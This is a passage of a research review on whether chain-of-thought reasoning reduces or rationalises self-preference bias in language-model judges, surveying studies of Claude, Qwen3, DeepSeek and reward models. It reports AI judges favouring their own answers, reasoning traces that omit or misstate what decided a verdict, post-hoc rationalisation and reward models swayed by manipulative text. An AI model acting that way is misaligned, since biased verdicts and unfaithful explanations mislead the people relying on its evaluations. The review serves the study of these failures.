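| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Mean | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.138 |

Prompted chain of thought lowered the mean coefficient by about a sixth. Most of the drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose coefficient fell by 0.096, or roughly three standard errors. The changes for the other three judges, including a small rise for DeepSeek-V3.2, were within one standard error of zero. This is modest evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference, and against the suggestion that it makes judges more confident in their own answers. However, the result applies only to judges that started with a strong bias. The researchers did not test whether the prompt would create a bias in a judge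 that had none.

Like the harmful rate, the coefficient can fall because verdicts become less stable. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 80% of pairs, and 60% of those verdicts favour itself. It then picks itself consistently in 48% of pairs, against a baseline of 40%, so its coefficient is 0.08. If reasoning made it contradict itself more often, so that only 50% of its verdicts were stable, it would pick itself consistently in 30% of pairs, against a baseline of 25%. The coefficient would drop to 0.05, although the judge still favoured itself in 60% of its stable verdicts. This may have happened with Qwen3, whose thinking version was less stable than its ordinary counterpart. It can't be ruled out because the paper reports only the coefficients for the reasoned verdicts, not the two shares behind them.

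The five-criteria prompt reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% and did better than chain of thought for all four judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* describes it as five separate choices followed by a majority vote, but the prompt printed in the appendix tells the judge to output a single letter and no explanation. If the researchers used that prompt, the judges wrote no reasoning, and the larger reduction came from telling them what to look for. On open-ended tasks, where judges otherwise choose their own standard, giving them criteria may limit the influence of their own taste more than letting them explain their verdicts does.

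## The same model with more or less thinking

Many recent models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, or at several levels of effort, using the same weights. Comparing these settings therefore isolates the effect of thinking from that of extra training. A 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude models made this comparison for self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4 chose itself less often when it thought more, but only because it declined to judge more often. The evidence on other judging biases is more extensive, and it suggests that thinking makes verdicts steadier when one answer is demonstrably better but can strengthen a bias when neither is.

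### What the comparison keeps fixed

Researchers vary the amount of thinking by turning reasoning on or off, by setting an effort level or a token limit, or by cutting a finished reasoning trace short and making the model answer from what is left.

A test of self-preference must keep the answers being compared fixed as well as the weights, so the model should write its answers once and judge them at every thinking setting.

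An effort setting also only loosely controls how much a model writes. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested seven models with thinking ceilings from 0 to 8,192 tokens, therefore counts the tokens each model actually used. A judge that needs 400 tokens to compare two short answers may write the same trace under a ceiling of 4,000 as under one of 8,000. Identical results at those two settings would then provide no evidence about the effect of thinking.

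### Claude Sonnet 4 at different efforts

The effort comparison builds on a test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). In one version, Claude picked the best of several AI models from their benchmark scores. In the other, it picked the best of several poems, each attributed to a different AI model. The researchers moved the attributions around, so the same poem appeared under different names, and they ran control prompts with code names in place of the real ones. The measure is roughly

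self-preference = P(picks the option that bears its name) − P(picks the same option under a code name)

All four Claude models in the test picked the poem with their own name on it significantly more often than expected from the control, and Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest bias. With the benchmark scores, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to pick itself and Sonnet 4.5 slightly more likely, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves.

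This test isolates the effect of a label. Claude need not have written the poem that bears its name, so it has no earlier mistake to repeat, and any preference for a familiar style cancels out as the names move between poems. In the studies of mathematics and code, by contrast, the judges compared answers they had written themselves, with no names attached.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test with an automated tool. One or more evaluator models write the scenarios, act them out with the model under test, and score its behaviour from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of scenarios scoring 7 or higher. With example transcripts in the style of the system card, three sets of 50 scenarios per model produced a similar ranking of the four Claude models.

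The researchers then varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could think. Its self-preference generally fell as thinking effort rose, with the biggest drop between medium and high. They show the drop in a chart but give no figures in the text.

The fall did not come from Sonnet 4 spreading its choices more evenly over the options. Instead, the model increasingly recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A refusal doesn't count as self-preference, so the rate can fall even if the remaining verdicts are as biased as before, as in this invented example of 100 scenarios:

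| | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own option | 50 | 30 |
| Picks another option | 50 | 30 |
| Declines to judge | 0 | 40 |
| Self-preference over all scenarios | 50% | 30% |
| Self-preference over verdicts given | 50% | 50% |

For someone asking Claude for advice, a refusal is a good outcome, because they learn about the conflict of interest and can ask someone else. An automated ranking needs a verdict for every pair. If the script drops the refusals, the ranking is as biased as the verdicts that remain. If the script counts them as ties, the bias shrinks. If the model withdraws only its own option and picks among the others, the ranking penalises the model even when its option was the best.

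A judge can decline to favour its own option only if it can identify or guess which option that is. Most evaluations hide the authors' names, so this could reduce self-preference only in a judge that recognised its own writing.

Even in Bloom, the link to Claude was probably sometimes hard to notice. The effort comparison used no example transcripts, and without them the evaluator, Claude Opus 4.1, tended to write looser scenarios. In one, the options were three anonymous research abstracts, including one that described a training method similar to Claude's. In another, they were three versions of a binary search program, including one in Claude's typical coding style. A model must notice the link before it can decline, and more thinking could help it do so.

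Gupta and colleagues count any choice of the linked option as self-preference, whatever reason the model gives. A model that picked at random among three options would have a self-preference rate of 33%, and one that picked the linked program because it was the best would also look biased. These errors matter less when comparing effort levels, provided the scenarios are similar at each level.

The measurement also depends on how much the evaluator reasons. When Gupta and colleagues varied this, the ranking of the four Claude models changed more than when they varied the examples or the length of the conversation. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly, was 0.38 for evaluator reasoning, 0.66 for examples and 0.63 for length. Sonnet 4 was particularly sensitive to the evaluator's effort, and it is the only model whose own effort the post relates to self-preference. The scoring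 itself seems sound, since Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts covering a range of behaviours.

The bias in newer Claude models may be too small for more thinking to reduce it visibly. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic tested whether models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the earlier Haiku 4.5. These figures compare models rather than effort levels. A researcher would need about 800 transcripts at each effort level to detect a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 points at two standard errors, assuming the difference between a transcript's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point.

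### Order, length and names

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking switched off and on, keeping the prompts otherwise the same. The test used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat requests. On ordinary chat it rose by only one point, from 95.1%.

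The researchers then made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, using a sample of 1,000 pairs, and measured how consistent the 4B model's verdicts were. The figures are percentages, averaged over the kinds of request in each test:

| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Name an author (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.2 | 93.2 |
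| Add an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |

Thinking helped most where the judge could check the answers. It raised the consistency of the judge's verdicts when the order of the answers changed by 20 points on reasoning questions, but not at all on ordinary chat, where consistency was already 95%.

The irrelevant sentence, such as one describing an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, is a useful control. After such a sentence was added, about 11% of verdicts were inconsistent without thinking and about 6% with thinking. Some of this inconsistency is probably random, because the models sampled their outputs with some randomness (slightly less with thinking). The better figures for order and length may therefore partly reflect more consistent verdicts in general, rather than greater resistance to those cues.

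Naming an author comes closest to a test of self-preference, since one of the names is the judge's own. The names changed slightly fewer verdicts than the irrelevant sentence without thinking, and about as many with it. The exception was difficult chat requests, where thinking lowered consistency from 85.7% to 83.7% when the prompt named an author, but raised it from 84.1% to 89.1% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence. Thinking may have made the judge pay more attention to the names there, but the gap could also be chance, since this is only one category of a 1,000-pair sample. Jayarao and colleagues also pool the results for the three names, so the verdicts could have moved towards Qwen3, away from it, or towards the human expert.

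None of these figures can be used to measure self-preference. A judge that always picked its own answer would get a perfect consistency score when the order of the answers changed. Greater consistency can even raise the harmful rate as Chen and colleagues measure it, because a more consistent judge produces fewer ties.

Self-preference also has different causes from length and order bias. Length and order have no bearing on whether an answer is correct, so a judge that works through the content has grounds to ignore them. But when the judge's own answer is wrong, the reasoning it uses to check that answer may still support it. A ten-point gain in resisting added length therefore can't be used to estimate how much thinking reduces self-preference.

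### Position bias when neither answer is better

Where there is no correct answer, reasoning can make position bias stronger. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models make economic choices with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Zero means no position bias, and the sign shows which position the model favours:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
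|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Qwen3's bias switched to the other position and became stronger. Reasoning also made the models' choices more deterministic in general, so their real preferences probably had a stronger effect too. The position bias may have grown less relative to those preferences than the table suggests.

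*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar division in position bias. Reasoning-model judges tended to favour the last option, but changing the order affected their verdicts much less on factual questions than on pairs where the standard was human preference. The paper suggests that the models treat later options as conclusions because their training data contain long reasoning followed by an answer. But DeepSeek-V3, not a specialised reasoning model, also favoured the last option, so the reasoning trace alone can't be the cause.

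When models have to find an answer in a set of documents, the documents' order affects reasoning models less than other models, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Here too, the model can check its answer against the text. This could also explain why thinking made Qwen3-4B's verdicts more consistent on RewardBench, while the thinking version of Qwen3-235B was less consistent than the ordinary version on pairs of equal quality. RewardBench pairs have a better answer for the judge to find, but when two answers are equally good, a longer trace has more chances to end up favouring either one.

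### Why trace length is a poor guide

A model's traces vary in length even at a single setting, so long traces can be compared with short ones. *Value Leakage* (2026) made this comparison on estimation questions where a model's values can lead it to prefer an answer on one side of a threshold. The researchers sorted each model's traces into five groups by length. In most models, longer traces were associated with less bias. For Claude Opus 4.7 at a very high effort setting, this was true for eight of nine questions.

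The researchers warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Most of the models wrote longer traces and tried more estimates when their first estimate fell on the unwelcome side. The first estimate therefore affected the length, and it may have affected the final answer too. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning tasks. A model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess, it tends to keep going over the problem.

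A judge could produce the same misleading correlation. Suppose it compares 100 of its own wrong answers with correct ones. In 60 cases, its new solution repeats the old mistake and matches its old answer, so it stops after 300 tokens. In the other 40, its new solution is correct and conflicts with its old answer, so it writes another 600 tokens checking both answers before picking the correct one. Self-preference is then 100% in the short traces and zero in the long ones. Yet making the judge write another 600 tokens in the first 60 cases might not change any of those verdicts.

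*BiasTrace* (2026) found the opposite correlation in Qwen3 models, where longer traces were more likely to end in a biased output, with an odds ratio of 4.09 for the logarithm of length. This was separate from the effect of a label for overthinking. Traces with that label averaged 885 tokens, and the rest averaged 378. The Qwen models were also the exception in *Value Leakage*, so the two results may reflect a real difference between model families. But an ambiguous prompt could cause both a long trace and a biased answer, so this correlation doesn't establish an effect of length either.

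Experiments that set the amount of thinking avoid this problem. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, raising the limit on thinking did not reliably reduce cognitive bias in any of the seven models. The tasks did not involve judging, so the result is only a reason not to assume that more thinking removes bias in general.

Cutting a trace short allows a closer comparison, because the model and the opening of the trace stay the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) stopped traces after 64, 128 or 256 tokens and made the models answer, using decisions such as whether to put a dog or a camera first. In ten of twelve comparisons, the models chose the dog, or its counterpart in other scenes, less often after the shortened trace than after the full one. In the other two, they chose it equally often. The later parts of the traces had therefore strengthened that preference.

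The same method would show whether a judge's preference for its own answer grows or shrinks as it reasons, but not what a lower effort setting does. A trace cut at 128 tokens stops partway through a longer argument, whereas a model at low effort may reach its conclusion within 128 tokens. The paper warns against equating the two.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) used pairs of matched prompts to measure how models' confidence changed along the reasoning trace. The models became more confident in whichever answer they were already moving towards. The confidence gap between the two prompts stayed near zero when both led to the same answer, but kept widening when they led to different answers.

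If judges behave in the same way, the apparent effect of thinking will depend on how a study records the verdict. Suppose a direct-answer judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.6 in each of ten pairs. After thinking, the probability is 0.95 in six pairs and 0.05 in the other four. The average barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.59, but a study that records only the more likely label will report that self-preference fell from 100% to 60%. This may be another reason why Chen and colleagues, who recorded labels, found less harmful self-preference on MMLU after reasoning, while Roytburg and colleagues, who averaged probabilities, did not.

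## What the reasoning traces show

Verdicts alone cannot show whether a judge found a mistake in its own answer or only justified the answer it already favoured. Reasoning traces might, but no published study appears to have coded judges' traces for self-preference. Work on other judging biases suggests that traces would be unreliable evidence, because the irrelevant cues that sway verdicts rarely appear in them. The reasoning can still change the verdict, so altering a trace and checking whether the verdict changes would provide better evidence than reading the trace.

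### Signs of correction and rationalization

Suppose the question asks for the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount. Answer A, which the judge wrote earlier, is $96, found by adding 20% to $80. Answer B, the rival's, is $100, found by dividing $80 by 0.8, and is correct. The two traces below are invented.

> Invented trace 1: "Let the original price be x. Then 0.8x = 80, so x = 100. B has 100 and A has 96. Taking 20% off 96 gives 76.80, so A is wrong. Taking 20% off 100 gives 80. B is better."

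> Invented trace 2: "A reverses the discount by adding the 20% back, which is clear and easy to follow. B divides by 0.8 without saying why. Let me double-check A: 80 × 1.2 = 96. That is right. B's explanation is thinner, so A is better."

In trace 1, the judge solves the question before comparing the answers, then applies the same test to both. In trace 2, it never solves the question. Its double-check only repeats A's multiplication, and it criticises B for a missing explanation although A doesn't justify its method either.

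Longer traces could contain other signs, such as a change of verdict or a remark that one answer looks like the judge's own work:

| What to look for | Suggests correction | Suggests rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the question | The judge reaches its own result before comparing | The judge adopts one answer's method or never solves the question |
| Checking | Both answers face the same test | The judge tests only the rival's answer, or checks its own by repeating its steps |
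| Change of verdict | The judge switches after naming a specific error | The judge names an error in its favoured answer but keeps its verdict |
| Authorship | The judge recognises its own writing and sets that aside or declines to judge | The judge recognises its own writing and trusts it more |
| Treatment of faults | The same fault costs both answers equally | The judge excuses a fault in one answer and punishes it in the other |

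None of these signs is conclusive. A judge that tries the problem again may repeat its old mistake, as the re-solving account predicts, and its trace could then look much like trace 2. The reasoning would be wrong, but it would still have produced the verdict. A judge might also have settled on B before writing trace 1, in which case the correct algebra only justified a verdict it had already reached.

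The control with stand-ins that give the same wrong answer would help here too. If the judge excused the mistake in its own answer of $96 but not in a stand-in's, that would be evidence of favouritism.

### Coding what judges write

Researchers have coded models' reasoning for related purposes, and some of their categories would suit studies of self-preference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines 9,831 traces in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B judged moral conflicts between two parties. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled nearly all of the traces for whether they showed early commitment or verification. Early commitment means leaning towards a verdict in the first third of the analysis, before weighing both sides. Verification means testing the reasoning, for instance by reconsidering a step or arguing the other side.

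Both labels need to be applied carefully when the judge is comparing answers. A judge that solves an easy question in two lines has a good reason to commit early. A judge can also write "let me double-check" and then test nothing, as in trace 2.

It would also be useful to record whether the judge found the correct solution and then dismissed it. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) does this for wrong verdicts about what it means to "revert" a value, with separate labels for whether the judge stated the right interpretation and whether that interpretation determined the verdict. In the case of self-preference, a judge that writes x = 100 and still picks $96 fails differently from one that never gets to 100.

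A coder must also decide what counts as a real reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an explanation passes only if it names a specific, substantive strength or weakness. Calling an answer "more complete" or praising its formatting isn't enough. But the researchers apply this test only to correct verdicts, so that references to "Answer A" match what the coder sees. A study of harmful self-preference would need to apply it to incorrect verdicts.

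Models used to label reasoning traces can miss most of the statements they are meant to find. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) compared two models' labels with human labels on 100 traces from cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. The task was to decide whether each trace contained an explicit statement that the hint had influenced the answer. GPT-oss-20b agreed with the human labels in 80% of cases and GPT-4o in 87%. But the published accuracy and error rates imply that the humans found such a statement in about 16 traces, of which GPT-oss-20b caught five and GPT-4o four. Answering "no" every time would have matched the human labels in about 84% of cases. A study that used a model to count how often judges' traces mention recognising their own writing could therefore report far too few cases, unless the researchers checked how many of the mentions found by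 humans the model also caught.

### Judges under pressure from a false majority

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* combines a comparison within model families with a reading of traces. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with the Llama 3.3 model it was built on. In one test, they inserted a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over four sets of answer pairs with known human preferences:

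| Family | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 32.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 | 27.8 |

Within the two model families, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its ordinary counterpart in seven of eight comparisons. The paper still concludes that reasoning models were no more robust than ordinary ones. The ordinary models do well as a group mainly because of GPT-4o, which lost only about seven points and has no reasoning counterpart in the study.

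The distilled model did less well on the factual questions. After the false claim, it kept its original verdict on 48% of mathematics questions and 47% of chemistry questions, compared with 64% and 55% for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1 changed its verdict less often than DeepSeek-V3 on both subjects. Some of these changes must be random, since all the models sampled their outputs with considerable randomness. The history and psychology results are harder to use because each reasoning model has identical published figures for the two subjects, which may be a copying error.

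The researchers also read traces to see how the claim took effect. They describe a reasoning model that first assesses the answers independently, then notes that the supposed majority disagrees, and gradually changes its criteria until they support the majority's answer. It still presents the verdict as its independent judgement. In a chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 started with the correct answer and abandoned it after reading a false claim with a citation.

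A change of verdict partway through a trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge corrected itself. It matters which way the verdict moved and whether the judge found an error or only lowered its standards. A judge could change its criteria in the same way to favor its own answer, valuing accuracy until it finds its own mistake and then valuing clarity instead. But the paper gives only individual examples and doesn't count how often the sequence occurs. Judges that resisted the false majority may have written similar traces up to the last step.

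### Text that sounds reflective

The same study tested whether text that merely sounds like reflection can sway a judge. It placed the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers. The DeepSeek models, including the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, then chose the later answer more often.

If a reasoning model's answers contain more remarks of this kind, the model could favour them as a judge because they look more carefully considered, without recognising them as its own. The experiment does not establish this, because the phrase appeared between the two answers and was part of neither. If a judge's own answer came first and ended with such a remark, the remark would come just before the rival's answer and might help the rival. Showing the answers in both orders could cancel much of the effect.

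Reflective-sounding phrases also had little chance to affect the verdicts in *Beyond the Surface*'s comparison of reasoning models, because the researchers removed the models' reasoning and had only the final answers judged. Those answers could still contain such phrases, but probably far fewer. A direct test would insert the same phrase into the judge's own answer, then into the rival's, and compare the verdicts with the answers shown in both orders.

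Judges that see a full trace alongside an answer may respond more to the trace than to who wrote it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models to judge their own answers immediately after writing them. The models accepted answers about as often as they did when acting as outside judges who could see the reasoning. Acceptance rates were very different when the reasoning was hidden. The researchers conclude that the visible reasoning misled the judges whether or not they had written it. However, the overall rates could hide a slight tendency for judges to accept their own wrong answers more often than wrong answers written by others.

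### Whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

A trace is faithful if the reasons written in it are the ones that decided the verdict. Researchers often test this by adding an irrelevant cue, checking whether the verdict changes, and looking for the cue in the trace.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary models by labelling one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapping the labels. On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points towards the answer with the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. A faithful judge should cite the date in roughly the share of cases where it changed the verdict.

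Mentioning the cue did not prevent the bias. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Labels giving the source as a human, a language model or unknown also affected the verdicts, and most judges mentioned these labels in 2% of explanations or fewer.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning traces than they seem. The prompt asked for the chosen answer and then a short reason, so if the judges followed that order, the reason could not have influenced the choice. When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, its reasoning could affect that verdict. The labels also never identified an answer as the judge's own.

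In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels naming a summary's source affect how judges explain their verdicts. They had one language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarization system. They also swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative ones. Five small judges compared the summaries, and the researchers report that the explanations changed substantially even where the verdict did not.

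The size of that change is doubtful. They measure it as

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

and report values of 0.75 to 0.81. That would require a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, but two explanations about the same pair of summaries should normally have a positive similarity. The published values may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, which the paper also defines.

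A measure of whether the explanations echoed the labels is also hard to interpret. An explanation scores 1 if its wording is closer to the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to the other. Explanations that leaned neither way should average about 0.5, and no judge averaged above about 0.43. Without scores for unlabelled summaries to compare against, these averages are weak evidence that the labels shaped the explanations.

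In another part of the study, judges gave verdicts under false labels and then learned the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of the verdicts they had given with a brief explanation, but only 5% to 22% when they had first written notes that quoted the texts and could not be edited afterwards. This suggests that writing down evidence in advance can make a judge less likely to change its verdict. The note-taking judges also declared far more ties, but ties probably don't explain all of the difference, because judges given a prompt that only listed four criteria also declared many ties and still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

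Fixed notes would not necessarily prevent self-preference. The judge chooses the quotations, so it could record the rival's faults carefully and its own faults only briefly. A list of criteria can limit the effect of a judge's own taste, but it can also help the judge justify a preference it already has. When the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, judges with the list favoured the padded summary more than judges without one, and their explanations more often echoed the padding.

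### Silence is not proof of rationalization

A judge's reasoning trace may omit one cause of the verdict and still describe the others accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. For example, a familiar style might lead a judge to check the rival's answer first, where it finds a real error. A trace that mentions only the error is incomplete, but the error may still have decided the verdict.

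In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning of five models with their answers to questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. They conclude that a model can give a biased answer without biased reasoning.

Measurement error could account for part of the gap. The researchers relied on another model, Llama-3-70B, to decide which pieces of reasoning were biased. If both measures contain random error,

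observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If each measure had a reliability of 0.8, for example, a true correlation of 0.75 would appear as 0.60. The result is still a reason not to treat a neutral trace as proof of a neutral verdict, but it doesn't show how often the two really differ.

When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning made the answers more biased. Reasoning text can therefore change an answer even if a model's own reasoning is a poor record of why it gave that answer. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about people, not grading answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in judges.

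*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On a harder set of comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. This suggests that giving an explanation usually affects a judge's verdicts, though it may make little difference for the strongest judges on hard comparisons.

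Models' internal activity provides more direct evidence of rationalization. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting that activity in the direction associated with a different answer changed the model's answer. When steered to a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it and sometimes drew a conclusion that did not follow from its reasoning. This shows that a model can settle on an answer before writing the argument for it. The experiment did not involve judges comparing their own answers.

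### Reward models that write a critique first

*Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* also argues that the reasoning is rationalization. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The researchers trained two reward models on the same data, one to write a critique before its score and the other to give only a score. Adding a confident closing sentence to an answer raised the first model's score by 0.20 standard deviations but did not raise the second model's score.

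They argue that the critique is a justification written after the fact and does not determine the score. When they asked the model whether an answer was written to game the score, it gave higher scores, and the increase was slightly larger for manipulated answers than for genuine ones. A small outside classifier easily detected the manipulation.

The difference between the two models could instead mean that the critique influenced the score. The model that wrote a critique was more easily swayed by the extra sentence, perhaps because it praised the confident tone and then scored accordingly. Alternatively, training on critiques may have changed how the model scores, whatever it writes.

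The researchers compared versions of the same answers with and without an added sentence. They did not compare a model's scores for its own answers with its scores for equally good answers by others, so this was not a test of self-preference. The "self" in the title refers to the model's failure to notice that someone is manipulating its own scores.

### Telling a judge that a verdict was its own

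If judges used reasoning to defend themselves, they might defend an earlier verdict more strongly when they knew it was theirs. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. The model reviewed an earlier verdict for signs of bias and then judged again. The prompt described the verdict as either the model's own or a different model's, and everything else stayed the same. The test covered seven kinds of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or answers with fabricated citations, with 500 examples of each.

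The label made almost no difference. The largest gap was 0.8 percentage points, on the test of whether verdicts stayed consistent when the order of the answers changed, and the score was slightly lower with the "own" label. For the other six biases, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points, and over all seven the differences cancel out. Even the largest gap is within the variation between runs, since the paper's three tables give 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% for what is meant to be the same method on that test.

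A judge could defend its own verdicts without any change in its accuracy, because upholding more of them would keep more correct ones as well as more wrong ones. The results for fabricated citations make this less likely. Claude's first verdict was wrong in 106 of those 500 cases, and Yin and colleagues report that the review did not turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. Its final accuracy was nearly the same under both labels, at 83.8% for "own" and 83.4% for "external".

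The reviews of these cases do contain something like rationalization. Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called the earlier verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected only 28 of the 106 mistakes, while a warning about this kind of bias before the first verdict corrected 62. The failure occurred under either label, and for this bias, at least, reasoning helped more before a verdict than after it.

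Claude did not write the answers in this test, and it saw only its earlier choice, without the reasoning behind it. The label showed who had made the choice, but Claude saw none of the style, method or mistakes found in a judge's own answer. The label's lack of effect therefore does not rule out a bias towards the judge's own text.

An answer's label and its text can bias a judge in opposite directions. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred answers labelled as human-written to those labelled as model-written. The paper contrasts this with studies without labels, in which judges favoured their own answers. A judge may be biased against machine-written text in general and still favour its own.

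### Experiments that could settle the cause

The best way to tell whether reasoning corrects a judge's self-preference or rationalizes it is to change the trace and check whether the verdict changes to match. The test should use cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is correct.

Cutting the trace at several points, as in the experiment with the dog and the camera, would show when the judge's preference for its own answer changes. If the probability it gives to that answer falls from 0.8 to 0.1 just after the judge finds its mistake, the trace probably corrected the verdict. If the probability stays at 0.8 throughout, the reasoning had no effect on the preference. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reasoning helped create the preference.

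Researchers can test a particular step by editing it. In trace 2, they could replace the repeated multiplication with a correct check (20% off $96 is $76.80) and let the judge continue. A paraphrase of the original step would serve as a control. If the correct check changes the verdict and the paraphrase doesn't, the judge is responding to the content of its reasoning. This alone would not prove that the original step caused the original verdict, since a judge may respond to a strong argument that it would never have written itself.

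Swapping traces would separate the influence of the text from that of the model reading it. A second model from another family judges the same pair, and each model then gives a verdict after reading either trace. The researcher first removes any sentence that states the verdict, because the models could simply copy it. The following invented figures give the probability of picking the first judge's wrong answer:

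| Model giving the verdict | After the first judge's trace | After the other model's trace |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Other model | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Here, changing the trace moves the probability of picking the first judge's answer by 45 points, while changing the model moves it by only 10. Most of the favouritism comes from the written argument, which also sways a model that didn't write the answer. If the first judge instead picked its own answer about 80% of the time after either trace, and the other model picked that answer about 25% of the time, the trace would have little effect on the verdict.

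With open models, researchers could also look for a verdict inside the model before the trace begins, but failing to find one would not prove that the judge was undecided. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 41 judges and found that changing a judge's internal activity could alter its verdict at earlier network layers than those where the verdict first became readable. A preference could therefore affect the verdict before researchers can detect it.

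Most of these experiments need the full trace, which isn't available for many of the strongest judges. According to *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show only summaries of their models' reasoning through the interfaces that researchers use. A summary can leave out a brief change of mind or a remark about authorship, and researchers cannot cut or edit the hidden reasoning. For now, outside researchers would have to run these tests mainly on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, or get access from the developers.
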